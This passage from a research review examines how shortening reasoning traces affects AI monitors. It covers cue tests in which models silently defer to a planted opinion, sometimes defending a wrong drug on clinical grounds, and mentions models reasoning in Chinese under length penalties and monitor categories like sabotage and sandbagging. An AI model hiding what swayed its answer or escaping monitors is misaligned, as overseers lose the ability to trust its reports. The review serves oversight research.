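Zeng and colleagues report losses of 33 to 51 points, but their figures mix two kinds of average. They average the four benchmark scores for the original models but pool all the problems for the fine-tuned models, which gives the easier MATH-500 more weight. Averaging the benchmark scores for both, as in the table, gives losses of 42 to 57 points.

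Qwen3-4B scored 53.0% with reasoning turned off, using 1,943 tokens per problem. The fine-tuned models used 4,161 to 7,258, so a user would have done better to turn reasoning off.

Zeng and colleagues blame the loss of self-corrections. Filtering reduced the average number of phrases such as "Wait" or "Actually" per trace from 8.53 to 0.58 for Phi-4 and from 33.27 to 3.19 for Qwen. Suppose a trace contains steps A and B, a wrong step C, a correction and then step D. If the filter removes C and the correction, the student learns to go straight from B to D without the information that led there.

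One problem asks for the sum of the proper divisors of the sum of the proper divisors of 284. The inner sum is 220, and the proper divisors of 220 add up to 284. One student used the right method but got 234 for the final sum and didn't check it. Another reached the right numbers and then repeated them until it hit the 8,192-token limit. A third tested whole numbers one by one as divisors of 284 and had reached 365 when it ran out of tokens.

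The fine-tuned models also tended to be more confident in wrong responses than in correct ones. In the original models, responses with more high-scoring tokens were more often correct, with a correlation of about 0.3. After fine-tuning, the correlation was between −0.40 and −0.53. A model stuck in a loop can predict its next token almost perfectly, so a monitor that used this kind of confidence as a sign of correctness would tend to rate wrong responses above correct ones.

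The experiment can't show that compression caused all of this. Zeng and colleagues didn't train any students on the full teacher traces, and learning from another model's traces may itself have done damage. The Qwen data was also poor, since 71% of the traces began with stock phrases about how difficult the question was and 18% had no answer in the required format.

Their account of "Wait" isn't consistent either. In the one trace they analyse closely, two useful early uses score above average and two wasteful later ones score far below it, so a filter with a suitable threshold would keep the useful ones. But they explain the failed distillation by saying that useful corrections also tend to score low, so no threshold can separate them from wasteful repetition. The drop in the number of markers doesn't show how many of the deleted ones were useful, so it can't settle this.

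They conclude that fine-tuning on compressed traces has structural faults that better settings can't fix, and they use reinforcement learning instead. DRP and ConMax are evidence against a conclusion that general. All three papers are consistent with the narrower claim that deleting self-corrections without repairing the text around them can ruin the training data. DRP's teacher may delete backtracking too, but it then rewrites what is left into a coherent explanation.

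That repair solves the student's problem but leaves the monitor's unsolved. For example, a teacher could rewrite DeepSeek-R1's trace for the earlier Python question as a direct argument for the right answer. A student could learn from it easily, but a reader wouldn't know that the model had changed its answer.

*Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) proposes removing "hmm", "wait" and similar self-talk for a different purpose, to stop other developers from training students on a model's traces. It argues that these words give a human reader very little information but strongly affect training, because the student model assigns them low probability. A trace that is useful to readers can therefore be poor training data, and DRP's better results suggest that a rewriter has to consider both uses.

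### Learning to skip steps

Distillation can shorten a trace until little or nothing is left. In *Can Language Models Learn to Skip Steps?*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) approached this limit gradually, using three artificial tasks with well-defined steps. The model solves equations written in unfamiliar symbols, adds numbers digit by digit, or follows a list of turns and reports which way it ends up facing.

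They first trained a model on full solutions, with an instruction such as "Solve it in 4 steps". Then they asked it to solve the same problems in one or two fewer steps and kept the correct answers that met the limit. They mixed these with the full solutions, trained the model again and repeated the cycle five times. Finally, they trained an ordinary model on the mixture without telling it how many steps to use.

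On the equations, Llama 2 7B almost always used the requested number of steps, but at first only 8.1% of its answers were correct when it had to skip one step and 2.8% when it had to skip two. By the end of the cycles, over 90% of its shortened solutions were correct. On the other two tasks, the model hardly ever skipped a step when asked, so Liu and colleagues supplied examples with omitted or merged steps.

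| Task and test problems | Accuracy, full solutions | Steps | Accuracy, after five cycles | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equations, same size as in training | 99.9% | 3.2 | 99.8% | 2.4 |
| Equations, larger | 85.9% | 4.8 | 90.7% | 4.1 |
| Equations, much larger | 7.9% | 11.6 | 8.1% | 10.9 |
| Addition, same size | 100% | 2.9 | 99.2% | 1.5 |
| Addition, one longer number | 0.1% | 3.3 | 14.0% | 1.5 |
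| Addition, two longer numbers | 0.0% | 3.7 | 4.8% | 2.1 |
| Directions, same size | 100% | 7.0 | 100% | 6.5 |
| Directions, 11–20 turns | 90.0% | 15.8 | 89.3% | 14.9 |
| Directions, 21–30 turns | 42.0% | 19.4 | 51.8% | 19.5 |

The model learned to skip steps on problems like those in its training data with almost no loss of accuracy. Liu and colleagues also point to better results on larger problems, but even after improving on longer additions, the model still got 86% of the easier set wrong. On the longest lists of turns, it improved by almost 10 points without using fewer steps, so skipping can't be the direct cause of that gain. The varied training data may have helped instead.

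A reader can work out the steps the model skipped from the ones around them, as with a pruned calculation in TokenSkip. The model must still do the missing work, presumably in its internal states while it produces the next step. At this stage, a trace begins to show results without showing how the model got them.

### Training on the final answer alone

Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Distilling System 2 into System 1*, removed the reasoning completely. The title refers to psychologists' distinction between slow, deliberate thinking (System 2) and fast, automatic thinking (System 1). A model first answers questions by a slow method that produces intermediate text. A program compares several attempts at each question and keeps the answers where they agree. The developer then discards the intermediate text and fine-tunes the model to give those answers immediately.

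This worked very well for Rephrase and Respond, in which the model restates a question before answering it. On a task that involved joining the last letters of several words, Llama 2 70B got 30% right when it answered directly, 44.5% when it rephrased the question first, and 98% after distillation. The distilled model could outperform rephrasing because it had learned from answers that several attempts agreed on, which are more reliable than the answer from a single attempt.

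System 2 distillation failed for step-by-step reasoning on GSM8K, where the distilled model solved far fewer problems than the same model when it wrote out its work.

Kang and colleagues also tested a method that trains a student to reason in its internal states instead of writing out steps. The 7B student scored 11.2% on GSM8K, compared with 37.4% for the student trained on full solutions. But it scored only 30.0% on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, which is worse than guessing. Something besides the missing steps probably went wrong, so the GSM8K figure is weak evidence that the steps were necessary.

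The failures suggest that problems with several dependent calculations are the hardest to solve without written steps. This fits Korbak and colleagues' argument from necessity, which applies to long chains of such calculations. Some models may be able to solve school maths problems without writing out the steps, but these models could not with the training they received.

A failed distillation doesn't prove that a task needs written reasoning. In the first cycle of the equation experiment, the model got only 8.1% of answers right when it skipped a step, but four more cycles showed that not every step was essential. The result depends on the model, the training method and the amount of practice, so a developer who relies on a task needing written reasoning would need to repeat the test as models improve.

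When training on answers succeeds, it can remove the text that a monitor would want. Yu and colleagues also distilled System 2 Attention, a method in which a model first rewrites the question without opinions and irrelevant details, then answers it. The distilled model resisted misleading opinions at least as well as the two-stage method. In the knee case, that would probably mean more correct answers. But with the two-stage method, a monitor could read the rewritten question and check whether the colleagues' opinion was gone. After distillation, it would see only the answer, "C" or, when the model gets it wrong, "A".

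## Monitoring traces shortened without retraining: OwlSight and token-budget tests

Researchers have mostly judged the methods described so far by accuracy and length. In *OwlSight*, Yan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) instead gave shortened traces to a monitor and measured how much worse it performed.

### How OwlSight works

OwlSight is a monitor that Yan and colleagues made by fine-tuning a 4-billion-parameter language model. The user describes a behaviour in the prompt, and OwlSight estimates the probability that the behaviour shaped a given trace. The description can be fine-grained, such as whether a scientist's claim moved the model towards answer B, or coarse, such as whether the model gave in to outside pressure. OwlSight reads the task and the trace but not the final response. A trace that mentions a cue and then rejects it should get a negative verdict.

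The training data cover 11 categories of behaviour. Three are capabilities: using a particular reasoning method, using a skill and following instructions. Five are safety problems: deception, sycophancy, reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored), sabotage and sandbagging (underperforming on purpose). The other three are hallucination, privacy leaks and jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training). Sycophancy is closest to the knee case because it includes changing an answer to match someone's opinion.

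### The compression test

Yan and colleagues had another model, DeepSeek-v4-flash, rewrite the traces. It had to remove redundant explanations and inessential transitions but keep the final answer, the facts, the numbers and any step that later reasoning depended on. A check then confirmed that each rewrite kept the answer and the key dependencies. The target length varied at random from trace to trace, but the published protocol gives no range or average, so we can't compare the results with those of other methods at the same compression rate.

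The table gives g-mean squared, multiplied by 100, before and after the rewriting. Guessing would score at most 25.

| Category | Fine-grained, full | Fine-grained, shortened | Coarse-grained, full | Coarse-grained, shortened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage | 83.9 | 72.3 | 69.6 | 59.7 |
| Privacy | 76.0 | 68.5 | 64.8 | 57.0 |
| Jailbreaks | 93.1 | 90.1 | 90.9 | 88.7 |
| Sandbagging | 96.9 | 93.9 | 86.1 | 86.6 |
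| Skill use | 78.1 | 75.2 | 71.0 | 75.7 |
| Sycophancy | 74.7 | 72.9 | 74.7 | 77.0 |
| Hallucination | 89.1 | 89.0 | 82.7 | 82.2 |
| Instruction following | 38.6 | 38.8 | 38.7 | 38.3 |
| Deception | 39.8 | 41.6 | 37.0 | 36.8 |
| Reward hacking | 7.5 | 9.6 | 38.5 | 39.5 |

Scores fell by 10 to 12 points for sabotage and about 8 for privacy. Yan and colleagues suggest that the evidence for these behaviours may lie in the details of the reasoning. The scores could also have fallen because a secret side goal or a leaked address is often irrelevant to the main task, so a rewriter focused on the answer may remove it as redundant. The sabotage sample was probably small. Its scores are consistent with a test of 56 traces of each kind, in which case the fine-grained drop comes from seven more wrong verdicts out of 112.

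The sycophancy scores barely changed, which is encouraging for the knee case. The small gains on deception and reward hacking mean little, because OwlSight was already poor at detecting them in full traces.

The table omits one of the 11 categories, reasoning method, because the paper's detailed results leave it out. Yan and colleagues report that the average over all 11 fell from 69.6 to 65.5 for fine-grained descriptions and from 66.8 to 60.8 for coarse-grained ones, but the ten listed categories lost only 2.6 and 1.3 points on average. For the coarse-grained average to be 60.8, reasoning method would have to score about 28 on shortened traces, compared with 66 on full ones, which would be by far the largest loss in the test. But the same calculation gives a fine-grained score of 69, slightly higher than before, so the published average may also be wrong.

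### Why the test may flatter compression

The rewriter had instructions to protect the structure of the argument, unlike the other methods. The next table compares what each method protects. Its last column gives an untested prediction of what would happen to sentence 4 of the invented knee trace, in which the model defers to its colleagues.

| Method | What it protects | Sentence 4 |
|---|---|---|
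| OwlSight's rewriter | The answer, facts, numbers and steps that later steps depend on | Probably kept, since the switch from C to A depends on it |
| Five-word limit | Nothing in particular | Depends on what the model thinks deserves a step |
| TokenSkip's classifier | Words that GPT-4 would tend to keep in a council transcript | "Colleagues" probably kept, "defer" uncertain |
| Entropy threshold | Steps the model was unsure about as it wrote them | Kept if unusual, deleted if routine |

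The instruction given to a rewriter matters more than the use of one. C3oT's rewriter only had to keep what was needed to solve the question, which wouldn't include a disclosure.

The test also held the model's behaviour fixed, because the model had already followed or rejected the cue before the rewriter shortened its trace. A model prompted or trained to be brief may behave differently. In *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?*, Zeng and colleagues measured how often Qwen3-8B responded safely to 400 harmful requests. The rate was 68.8% normally, 65.3% with TokenSkip and 63.0% with "Be concise". TokenSkip also lowered accuracy on a test in 29 languages from 65.9% to 60.3%, while "Be concise" raised it to 69.0%. They describe TokenSkip as training-free, but the original method fine-tunes the model, so their version may differ. No monitor read these traces, but the results show that shortening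 can change the behaviour a monitor would have to assess.

Finally, OwlSight was trained on 17,812 questions about these same kinds of behaviour, and the fine-grained descriptions specified exactly which influence to look for. On full traces, four general-purpose models scored between 39.0 and 55.1 with coarse-grained descriptions, well below OwlSight's 66.8. Yan and colleagues report no scores for those models on shortened traces, but a general-purpose model prompted to monitor them could lose more than OwlSight did.

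Yan and colleagues chose OwlSight's decision threshold using full traces and didn't adjust it for shortened ones, so some of the loss might disappear with a new threshold.

### A monitor on Chain of Draft, token budgets and fine-tuned models

A more direct test exists for some of the methods. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating CoT Monitorability in Large Reasoning Models*, ran a monitor on Qwen3-4B while the model was actually using short traces. (Chain of Draft's software test came from a different Yang.) They compared four ways of shortening its reasoning:

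- **Chain of Draft**, with the original authors' prompt.
- **TALE-EP**, in a version that searches for the lowest token budget that keeps the answer accurate.
- **NoThinking**, which inserts a sentence into the trace to say that the thinking is finished.
- **Fine-tuning on short traces.** The model solved each GSM8K training problem 16 times and learned from its two shortest correct solutions.

Four other methods made the model reason for longer, for example by having it review its own solution or by taking a majority vote over several attempts. The questions covered competition maths, graduate-level science and morality. Each came with one of eight cues pointing to a wrong answer, such as a professor's opinion, a metadata field or a message that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer. GPT-5-nano judged whether the model acknowledged using the cue, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite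 served as the monitor.

Yang and colleagues report the results as correlations with average output length across the eight methods:

| Measure | Correlation with length |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.777 |
| Acknowledging the cue but keeping the original answer | 0.732 |
| Acknowledging the cue | 0.629 |
| Switching to the cued answer | −0.531 |
| Switching without acknowledging the cue | −0.630 |

The monitor also missed fewer switches when outputs were longer. These results support the concern about brevity less strongly than they appear to. If each method contributes one point, a correlation must exceed about 0.71 to be significant at the 5% level, and only the first two do. Half of the methods lengthen the reasoning, so the correlations may mostly reflect the benefits of extra work rather than the harm from shortening. They also don't show whether Chain of Draft did better or worse than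 a token budget at the same length.

The measures themselves have a problem. To estimate how often the model switched without acknowledging the cue, Yang and colleagues multiply two overall rates:

hidden influence = (1 − share of traces acknowledging the cue) × share of answers switched by the cue

The formula assumes that switching answers and acknowledging the cue are independent, but a monitor's usefulness depends on how often they occur together. Suppose that 20 of 100 answers switch and 20 traces acknowledge the cue. The formula gives 0.8 × 0.2, or 16%, for hidden influence. The true figure is 0% if all 20 acknowledgements are in traces whose answers switched, and 20% if none are.

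The monitor also raised far too many false alarms. With ordinary traces from Qwen3-4B, 49% of all responses, by a similar formula, were flagged despite keeping their original answer, while only 3% were missed switches. A monitor that flags nearly every response will miss few switches, however short the traces are.

In one published example, the monitored model wrote that the metadata pointed to C but its own analysis pointed to B, and it answered B. The monitor still judged that it had relied on the metadata. If a monitor confuses mentioning a cue with following it even when the trace spells out the difference, it will have more trouble with a draft such as "Colleagues favour A", which doesn't say whether the model followed the cue.

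### Does a larger budget produce more disclosures?

Zaman and Srivastava state in their abstract that larger inference budgets greatly increase how often models mention a hint, and that tight token limits may explain much of what looks like unfaithfulness. They varied the number of traces sampled for each question rather than the number of tokens, so their results aren't direct evidence about short traces. They decided against a larger token budget because a model may stop early anyway, and forcing it to continue could produce text unlike its normal reasoning.

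Their measure is the chance that at least one of k traces discloses the hint:

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here n is the number of sampled traces that switched to the hinted answer, c is the number of those that disclose the hint, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k traces from n. If 4 of 40 traces disclose the hint, the score is 0.10 for k = 1 and 0.88 for k = 16.

When the hint was the Stanford professor's opinion, Gemma 3 4B scored close to 0.9 at 16 traces, while two small Llama models stayed below 0.5. Extra traces made little difference for these three models when the hint was in metadata or marked by black squares. Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, improved with extra traces for all three kinds of hint.

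A monitor normally reads one trace, so the single-trace score is more relevant. When Gemma generated one trace per question, always choosing the most probable next token, it disclosed the professor's hint in only 17% to 20% of the answers that switched.

Errors by the automated judge may also have inflated the scores. In a manual check of 100 traces, only 36% of the disclosures it reported were real, and it falsely reported a disclosure in 11% of the traces that had none. If such errors were independent, the judge would report at least one disclosure in a set of 16 traces without any about 85% of the time. The errors can't be spread that evenly across hints, because the scores for the other hints hardly rose. But they could account for part of the rise with the professor's hint, where a trace may mention the professor without following the advice.

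Sampling several short traces could still help a monitor. If shortening keeps 30% of the tokens, three short traces use slightly fewer tokens than one full trace. If each has an independent 40% chance of containing the disclosure, at least one will contain it 78% of the time. This wouldn't help with a cue that the model never mentions.

### Is a trace unfaithful if it leaves out the hint?

Zaman and Srivastava argue more broadly that leaving out a hint doesn't by itself make a trace unfaithful. A trace is a short account of a very large computation, so it has to leave things out, but it can still describe reasoning that the model used.

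To support this, they took traces that didn't mention the hint, replaced each with three dots and checked whether the answer changed, which would show that the trace had mattered. With black squares as the hint, the answer changed for 47 of 65 such traces from Qwen3-32B on one set of science questions. With metadata as the hint, it changed for only 1 of 471 from Llama 3.3 70B. Traces that leave out the hint therefore vary widely in how much they affect the answer, which fits their claim that we can't tell from the omission alone whether a trace mattered.

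The argument about faithfulness is convincing, but it does little to help a monitor. Suppose the knee trace leaves out sentence 4, and its remaining case for gout does lead the model to answer A. The trace would pass the three-dots test, but a reader still wouldn't learn that the colleagues' opinion had prompted the case for gout, whether we call the trace unfaithful or merely incomplete. Zaman and Srivastava accept that checking for a mention is a useful test of what a model reports.

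Their explanation also makes shortening more worrying. If models leave out hints because they have to be selective about what goes in a trace, a method that forces them to be more selective should lead to more omissions.

A cue's influence seems harder to detect when it goes unmentioned. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which a monitor detected 60% to 94% of changes in behaviour when the cue's influence was explicit. When it was implicit, detection fell by 41 to 46 points in two of the four settings. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) found that when a hint influenced an open-weight reasoning model, neither the trace nor the answer acknowledged it in 11.8% of cases. It proposes monitoring the model's internal states for those cases.

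A mention isn't a reliable measure of influence either. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) compared acknowledgement of an authority's opinion with the causal effect that activation patching could restore. Across 30 traces, the correlation was almost exactly zero. Thirty traces are too few to show that the two are unrelated, especially since the researchers had selected traces with large effects. They had set aside two more because they hinted at deference without clearly attributing the answer to it. Shortening could well produce more traces of that kind.

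### The missing experiment

No study seems to have run a monitor on the output of models trained with TokenSkip, entropy pruning or a teacher's rewritten traces. Yang and colleagues tested Chain of Draft and fine-tuning on short traces, but their tests don't give a usable score for each method. The closest comparisons use reinforcement learning, where Lewis-Lim and colleagues found that disclosures mostly remained in the traces except under very heavy compression.

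A good experiment would start with one reasoning model and make a version of it for each shortening method, with settings that keep about the same share of the trace. It would need two controls, the original model and a copy fine-tuned on its own full traces. The second is needed because fine-tuning alone might change how often a model discloses a cue.

The researcher would then ask every version the same multiple-choice questions many times, with and without a cue. The model should rarely give the cued answer to these questions when the cue is absent. Some cues should point to the right answer, so that disclosures don't appear only beside mistakes. The monitor should be an ordinary language model, with a prompt that asks it to look for undue influence but doesn't identify the cue.

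The main result would be each method's adjusted g-mean squared, but the number of missed cases also matters. Suppose the original model follows the cue in 100 answers and the monitor catches 80. If a model with shortened traces follows it in 200 and the monitor catches 160, the detection rate is still 80%, but missed cases have doubled from 20 to 40.

The sample would have to be fairly large. With 400 cue-driven answers per method and a detection rate near 70%, the margin of error on the difference between two methods is about 6 points. That is precise enough to clearly detect a loss as large as OwlSight's on sabotage, but not a loss of 2 or 3 points.

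Finally, to help explain any loss, the researcher could prune the original model's full traces with TokenSkip's classifier and give them to the same monitor. If the monitor does equally badly on these and on the trained model's own short traces, deleting the words probably caused the loss. If it does worse on the trained model's traces, training has probably also changed what the model writes down.

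## Monitoring models trained to reason briefly

The closest evidence on models trained to be brief comes mostly from reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers in fewer tokens. Pruning and distillation instead train a model to imitate short text prepared by a program or a teacher. Under reinforcement learning, a disclosure disappears only if the model itself stops writing it, whereas the classifier in TokenSkip or GPT-4 in C3oT may already have removed it from the training examples.

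Some results should still carry over between training methods. If a model discloses a cue in a very short trace after reinforcement learning, lack of room can't be what prevents disclosure, whatever the training method. Developers also tend to train on maths problems whichever of these methods they use. Those problems contain no misleading cues, so whether a model discloses cues afterwards depends on how a habit learned on maths extends to other questions.

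Disclosure rates are much less likely to carry over. A reward for short traces counts every token equally, whereas TokenSkip removes mainly connecting words from its training text. A model trained on that text could omit "so I will defer to them" on a medical question even if a model trained by reinforcement learning kept it.

### Three kinds of length pressure

Lewis-Lim and colleagues (2026) trained three open reasoning models, Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Olmo3-7B, on 2,223 competition maths problems, using three methods to control response length. ThinkPrune cuts off every response at a fixed limit, here 3,000 or 4,000 tokens, and rewards it if the correct answer has appeared by then. L1 puts a target length in the prompt and penalises the model for missing it in either direction. A group length penalty compares several responses to the same problem and favours the shorter correct ones.

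For a response that is correct (1) or wrong (0), the last two rewards are:

L1 reward = correct − α × |target − length|

group reward = correct + β × (0.5 − (length − shortest) / (longest − shortest))

The constants α and β set the strength of the pressure toward short responses. In a group of responses ranging from 1,000 to 3,000 tokens, a correct response of 1,000 tokens gains 0.5β, one of 2,000 tokens gains nothing, and one of 3,000 tokens loses 0.5β. A wrong response gains nothing for being short.

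ThinkPrune gives no incentive to shorten traces that already fit within the limit, while the group penalty always favours the shortest correct response, however short the whole group is. Lewis-Lim and colleagues ran L1 with targets of 512, 1,000 and 3,000 tokens. In total, they used five settings for each model, or 15 in all.

### Predicting the model's answers to related cases

The faithfulness test used seven sets of questions. In six of them, the model predicted something about a person, such as whether a patient had diabetes, from a short description. In the seventh, it decided which group of people a self-driving car should spare. Three other language models then predicted the first model's answer to a similar case, with and without its reasoning trace.

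The faithfulness score in the table is the gain defined earlier, expressed as a percentage. Consistency is the share of ten repeated answers that match the model's most common answer. The accuracy and trace lengths come from a separate test on MATH-500.

| Model | Training | MATH-500 accuracy | MATH-500 tokens | Faithfulness | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Original | 92% | 4,406 | 29.8% | 90.9% |
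| | ThinkPrune | 91% | 1,781 | 29.6% | 91.3% |
| | Group penalty | 91% | 855 | 33.1% | 90.9% |
| | L1, 512 | 68% | 347 | 30.6% | 89.4% |
| | L1, 1,000 | 70% | 429 | 26.4% | 89.3% |
| | L1, 3,000 | 87% | 2,687 | 25.3% | 87.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | Original | 89% | 5,497 | 32.7% | 89.1% |
| | ThinkPrune | 93% | 1,061 | 29.0% | 87.9% |
| | Group penalty | 90% | 893 | 23.0% | 84.9% |
| | L1, 512 | 69% | 436 | 24.6% | 88.0% |
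| | L1, 1,000 | 75% | 752 | 24.3% | 87.1% |
| | L1, 3,000 | 87% | 2,474 | 26.4% | 86.2% |
| Olmo3-7B | Original | 92% | 5,050 | 38.4% | 91.9% |
| | ThinkPrune | 93% | 3,410 | 38.5% | 91.5% |
| | Group penalty | 90% | 1,467 | 29.7% | 88.8% |
| | L1, 512 | 68% | 1,231 | 21.5% | 84.7% |
| | L1, 1,000 | 71% | 1,292 | 21.3% | 84.4% |
| | L1, 3,000 | 67% | 1,422 | 20.3% | 83.2% |

Faithfulness fell significantly in 11 of the 15 settings. The most encouraging exception is Qwen3-8B with the group penalty. On the seven prediction tasks, its traces shrank by 65%, to about 350 tokens, while faithfulness rose from 29.8% to 33.1%. The two scores' confidence intervals overlap, so the rise may be due to chance, but a large loss is unlikely.

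Across the 15 settings, changes in faithfulness correlated more strongly with changes in consistency (0.87) than with changes in trace length (0.46). Inconsistent answers limit how well any predictor can do, even one with access to the trace.

Olmo's answers about diabetes show how this happens. The original model answered yes for every patient with diabetic glucose levels and no for 99% of the others, and its traces described glucose as the deciding factor. After L1 training with the 1,000-token target, it answered yes in 91% of samples for patients with diabetic levels, about half for those with prediabetic levels and a quarter for those with normal levels. Its traces still described prediabetic glucose as the main risk factor. The traces had changed much less than the answers, and faithfulness on this task dropped from 76.7% to 11.8%.

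Training sometimes made a model more consistent. On a bank marketing task, L1 raised Qwen3-4B's consistency from 74.7% to 83–85% and its faithfulness by about 20 points.

Inconsistency doesn't account for all of the losses. Lewis-Lim and colleagues estimated that the lower ceiling on what any predictor could achieve caused more than half of the loss in eight of the 11 settings, but only 24% and 28% of it for Qwen3-4B with the two tighter L1 targets. In those two cases, the traces themselves probably became less informative. These estimates assume that a trained model would otherwise reach the same fraction of its ceiling as the original, which may not be true.

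Traces were least useful when the model's answer changed between the two cases. For these pairs, reading the original models' traces lowered the predictors' accuracy by 2 to 3 points, even though a perfect predictor would have gained 6 to 10. After training, the traces lowered the predictors' accuracy by a further 3 to 8 points in 10 of the 15 settings.

In one example, two patients differ only in their genetic risk of diabetes, which is low for the first and medium for the second. The original Olmo model answers no for the first and yes for the second. In its trace for the first patient, the model mentions the low genetic risk but dismisses it and attributes its answer to glucose. All three predictors that read this trace wrongly predicted a no for the second patient, while all three that did not read it correctly predicted a yes. The longer trace of a model not trained to reason briefly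 can therefore also mislead a reader about which factor decided the answer.

Some of the worst results come from models that would be of little practical use. L1 cut Olmo's accuracy on MATH-500 from 92% to about 70%, and the model evidently had not learned to follow its length target, since it wrote between 1,231 and 1,422 tokens whether the target was 512 or 3,000. ThinkPrune and the group penalty lowered accuracy on MATH-500 by at most 2 points. Faithfulness held up in three of those six settings but fell by roughly 4 to 10 points in the other three, so a developer who checked only maths accuracy could still miss a substantial loss of faithfulness.

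### Detecting cues in the shorter traces

Lewis-Lim and colleagues tested monitorability with two kinds of cue. In the sycophancy test, the model helps a user make a decision and also receives information about the user's views, either as a short profile or as raw material, such as emails or browsing history, from which it has to infer them.

The medical test has 150 questions with five options each. The cue always names a wrong option, in a sentence such as "Most of your colleagues believe that A is the correct answer" or a claim that doctors most often choose that option. The invented knee case is almost exactly like this.

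The monitor, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, received the question, the exact cue and the trace, but not the final answer. Knowing the cue makes its task easier than having to find an unknown influence.

| Cue | Models and training | Monitor's g-mean squared |
|---|---|---|
| User's views | All trained models | At most 0.08 below the original model |
| Medical | Most trained models | Usually at most 0.1 below the original |
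| Medical | All three models, L1 with 512-token target | More than 0.2 below the original |
| Medical | Qwen3-4B, L1 with 512-token target | 0.62, down from 0.87 |
| Medical | Olmo3-7B, L1 with 512-token target | 0.49 |
| Medical | Qwen3-8B, ThinkPrune | 0.83 |

The sycophancy scores held up even where traces were about 70% shorter. The shortest traces still opened with a summary of the user's profile and connected the answer to it. This may be partly because the task is to help that particular user, so the user's views are obviously relevant. Colleagues' opinions are less central to a medical problem, and a model trained to be brief might leave them out.

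The losses on medical questions correlated at 0.68 with how much training had shortened a model's traces relative to their original length. A fixed minimum length wouldn't have prevented these losses. Olmo with the 512-token target wrote longer traces than Qwen3-8B with ThinkPrune, yet the monitor scored 0.49 on Olmo and 0.83 on Qwen3-8B.

Relative compression probably isn't the only cause. On MMLU-Redux, a general-knowledge test, the group penalty cut Olmo's traces to 19% of their original length and L1 with the 512-token target cut them to 25%, but Lewis-Lim and colleagues name only the L1 setting as an exception to the small losses. L1 may have shortened traces more than the group penalty did on the medical questions. But L1 with this target also greatly lowered every model's accuracy, and a model that has lost some of its ability to reason may also be worse at explaining itself.

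The disclosures disappeared in two ways. When Qwen3-8B gave the cued answer, the monitor classified the trace as ignoring the cue in 6% of the original model's responses and 40% of those from the model trained with the 512-token target. For Qwen3-4B, the share of traces that kept the cue but presented it as support for a medical argument rose from 11% to 37%. In one of these, Qwen3-4B wrote that colleagues had "correctly" identified a bone cancer as the side effect in question.

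Another question describes a 15-year-old who develops rigid muscles and a high temperature after surgery. The right treatment is dantrolene, but the cue claims that doctors most often choose cyproheptadine. Both versions of Qwen3-8B chose cyproheptadine. The original cited the cue as its reason, while the version trained to reason briefly argued for the drug on clinical grounds. A reader without medical training would be unlikely to notice anything wrong with that argument.

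The drop in the monitor's score understates the effect on Qwen3-4B, because training also made this model easier to sway. The medical cues raised the original model's rate of cued answers by 21 percentage points. After training with the 512-token target, the colleagues' opinion raised it by 31 points and the claim about doctors by 26. Guan and colleagues note that g-mean squared is often close to the share of cases a monitor catches, because false alarms are usually rare. By that rough estimate, the monitor would miss about 27 of 210 cue-driven answers per 1,000 questions before training and about 108 of 285 afterwards. Sycophancy hardly increased in any of the trained models.

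A high score on a cue test should also be checked against the scores of simpler rules. Suppose a model gives the cued answer 10% of the time without a cue. A rule that flags every response with that answer catches every case, and its true negative rates are 0.9 without the cue and 1 with it. It would score √0.9, or about 0.95, even though it ignores the reasoning. Guan and colleagues found that their monitors rarely raised a false alarm on cases written so that the model mentions a cue but gives the cued answer for another reason.

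*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* found this weakness in a small experiment with authorities' opinions. A monitor could tell changed answers from unchanged ones, but a rule that looked only at the final answer did just as well. Lewis-Lim's monitor can't have relied on such a rule throughout, since it often classified short traces ending in the cued answer as having ignored the cue. The fall from 0.87 to 0.62 therefore reflects a change in the text.

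According to Lewis-Lim and colleagues, two earlier experiments on length penalties had conflicting results. In one, the penalty had no consistent effect on monitorability, though the models learned to cheat by reasoning in Chinese. In the other, it reduced monitorability in toy tasks. None of this work covers long tasks in which a model acts as an agent. Lewis-Lim and colleagues considered a benchmark of hidden sabotage, but even models with 32 billion parameters couldn't complete its tasks reliably enough to test.

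### Coverage and legibility after compression

Anwar and colleagues measured something different in a much larger model. They trained OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B on GPQA's science questions, with a reward for correct answers and a penalty for long ones. The penalty applied only when all eight responses to a question were correct. Responses up to the median length then lost nothing, and the penalty grew from there to 1 for the longest:

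reward = correct − (length − median) / (longest − median)

A newer OpenAI model, GPT-5.6-Luna, graded the traces from 0 to 4 for coverage and legibility, following Emmons and colleagues. Anwar and colleagues call the geometric mean of the two grades monitorability:

score = √(coverage × legibility)

This score measures whether a trace is complete and readable enough that a monitor could use it. It involves no cue or misbehaviour, and no monitor has to detect anything.

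| | Original | After 100 steps | After 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median GPQA trace, tokens | 681 | 315 | 230 |
| Score, GPQA-Diamond | 3.794 | 3.617 | 3.480 |
| Score, AIME | 3.869 | 3.734 | 3.628 |
| Score, MMLU-Pro | 3.958 | 3.910 | 3.872 |
| Accuracy, GPQA-Diamond | 50.4% | 46.5% | 44.3% |
| Accuracy, AIME | 77.9% | 60.8% | 58.8% |
| Accuracy, MMLU-Pro | 78.6% | 76.7% | 75.5% |

After 200 steps, the median trace had lost two thirds of its length and the score on GPQA-Diamond had fallen by 0.314. If every trace had stayed perfectly legible, this drop would mean that coverage fell from about 3.6 to 3.0, a modest loss for such short traces. The losses on the other two benchmarks show that what the model learned on science questions carried over to competition maths and general knowledge.

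Anwar and colleagues describe the loss in accuracy as slight. That is fair for MMLU-Pro, but accuracy on AIME fell by 19 points, which is about 11 or 12 of the 60 problems. Some of the missing text was evidently needed to solve them.

They then trained the compressed model further, with a reward for traces that make its output easier to predict. This recovered 56.3% of the loss on GPQA-Diamond while keeping 80.2% of the token savings.

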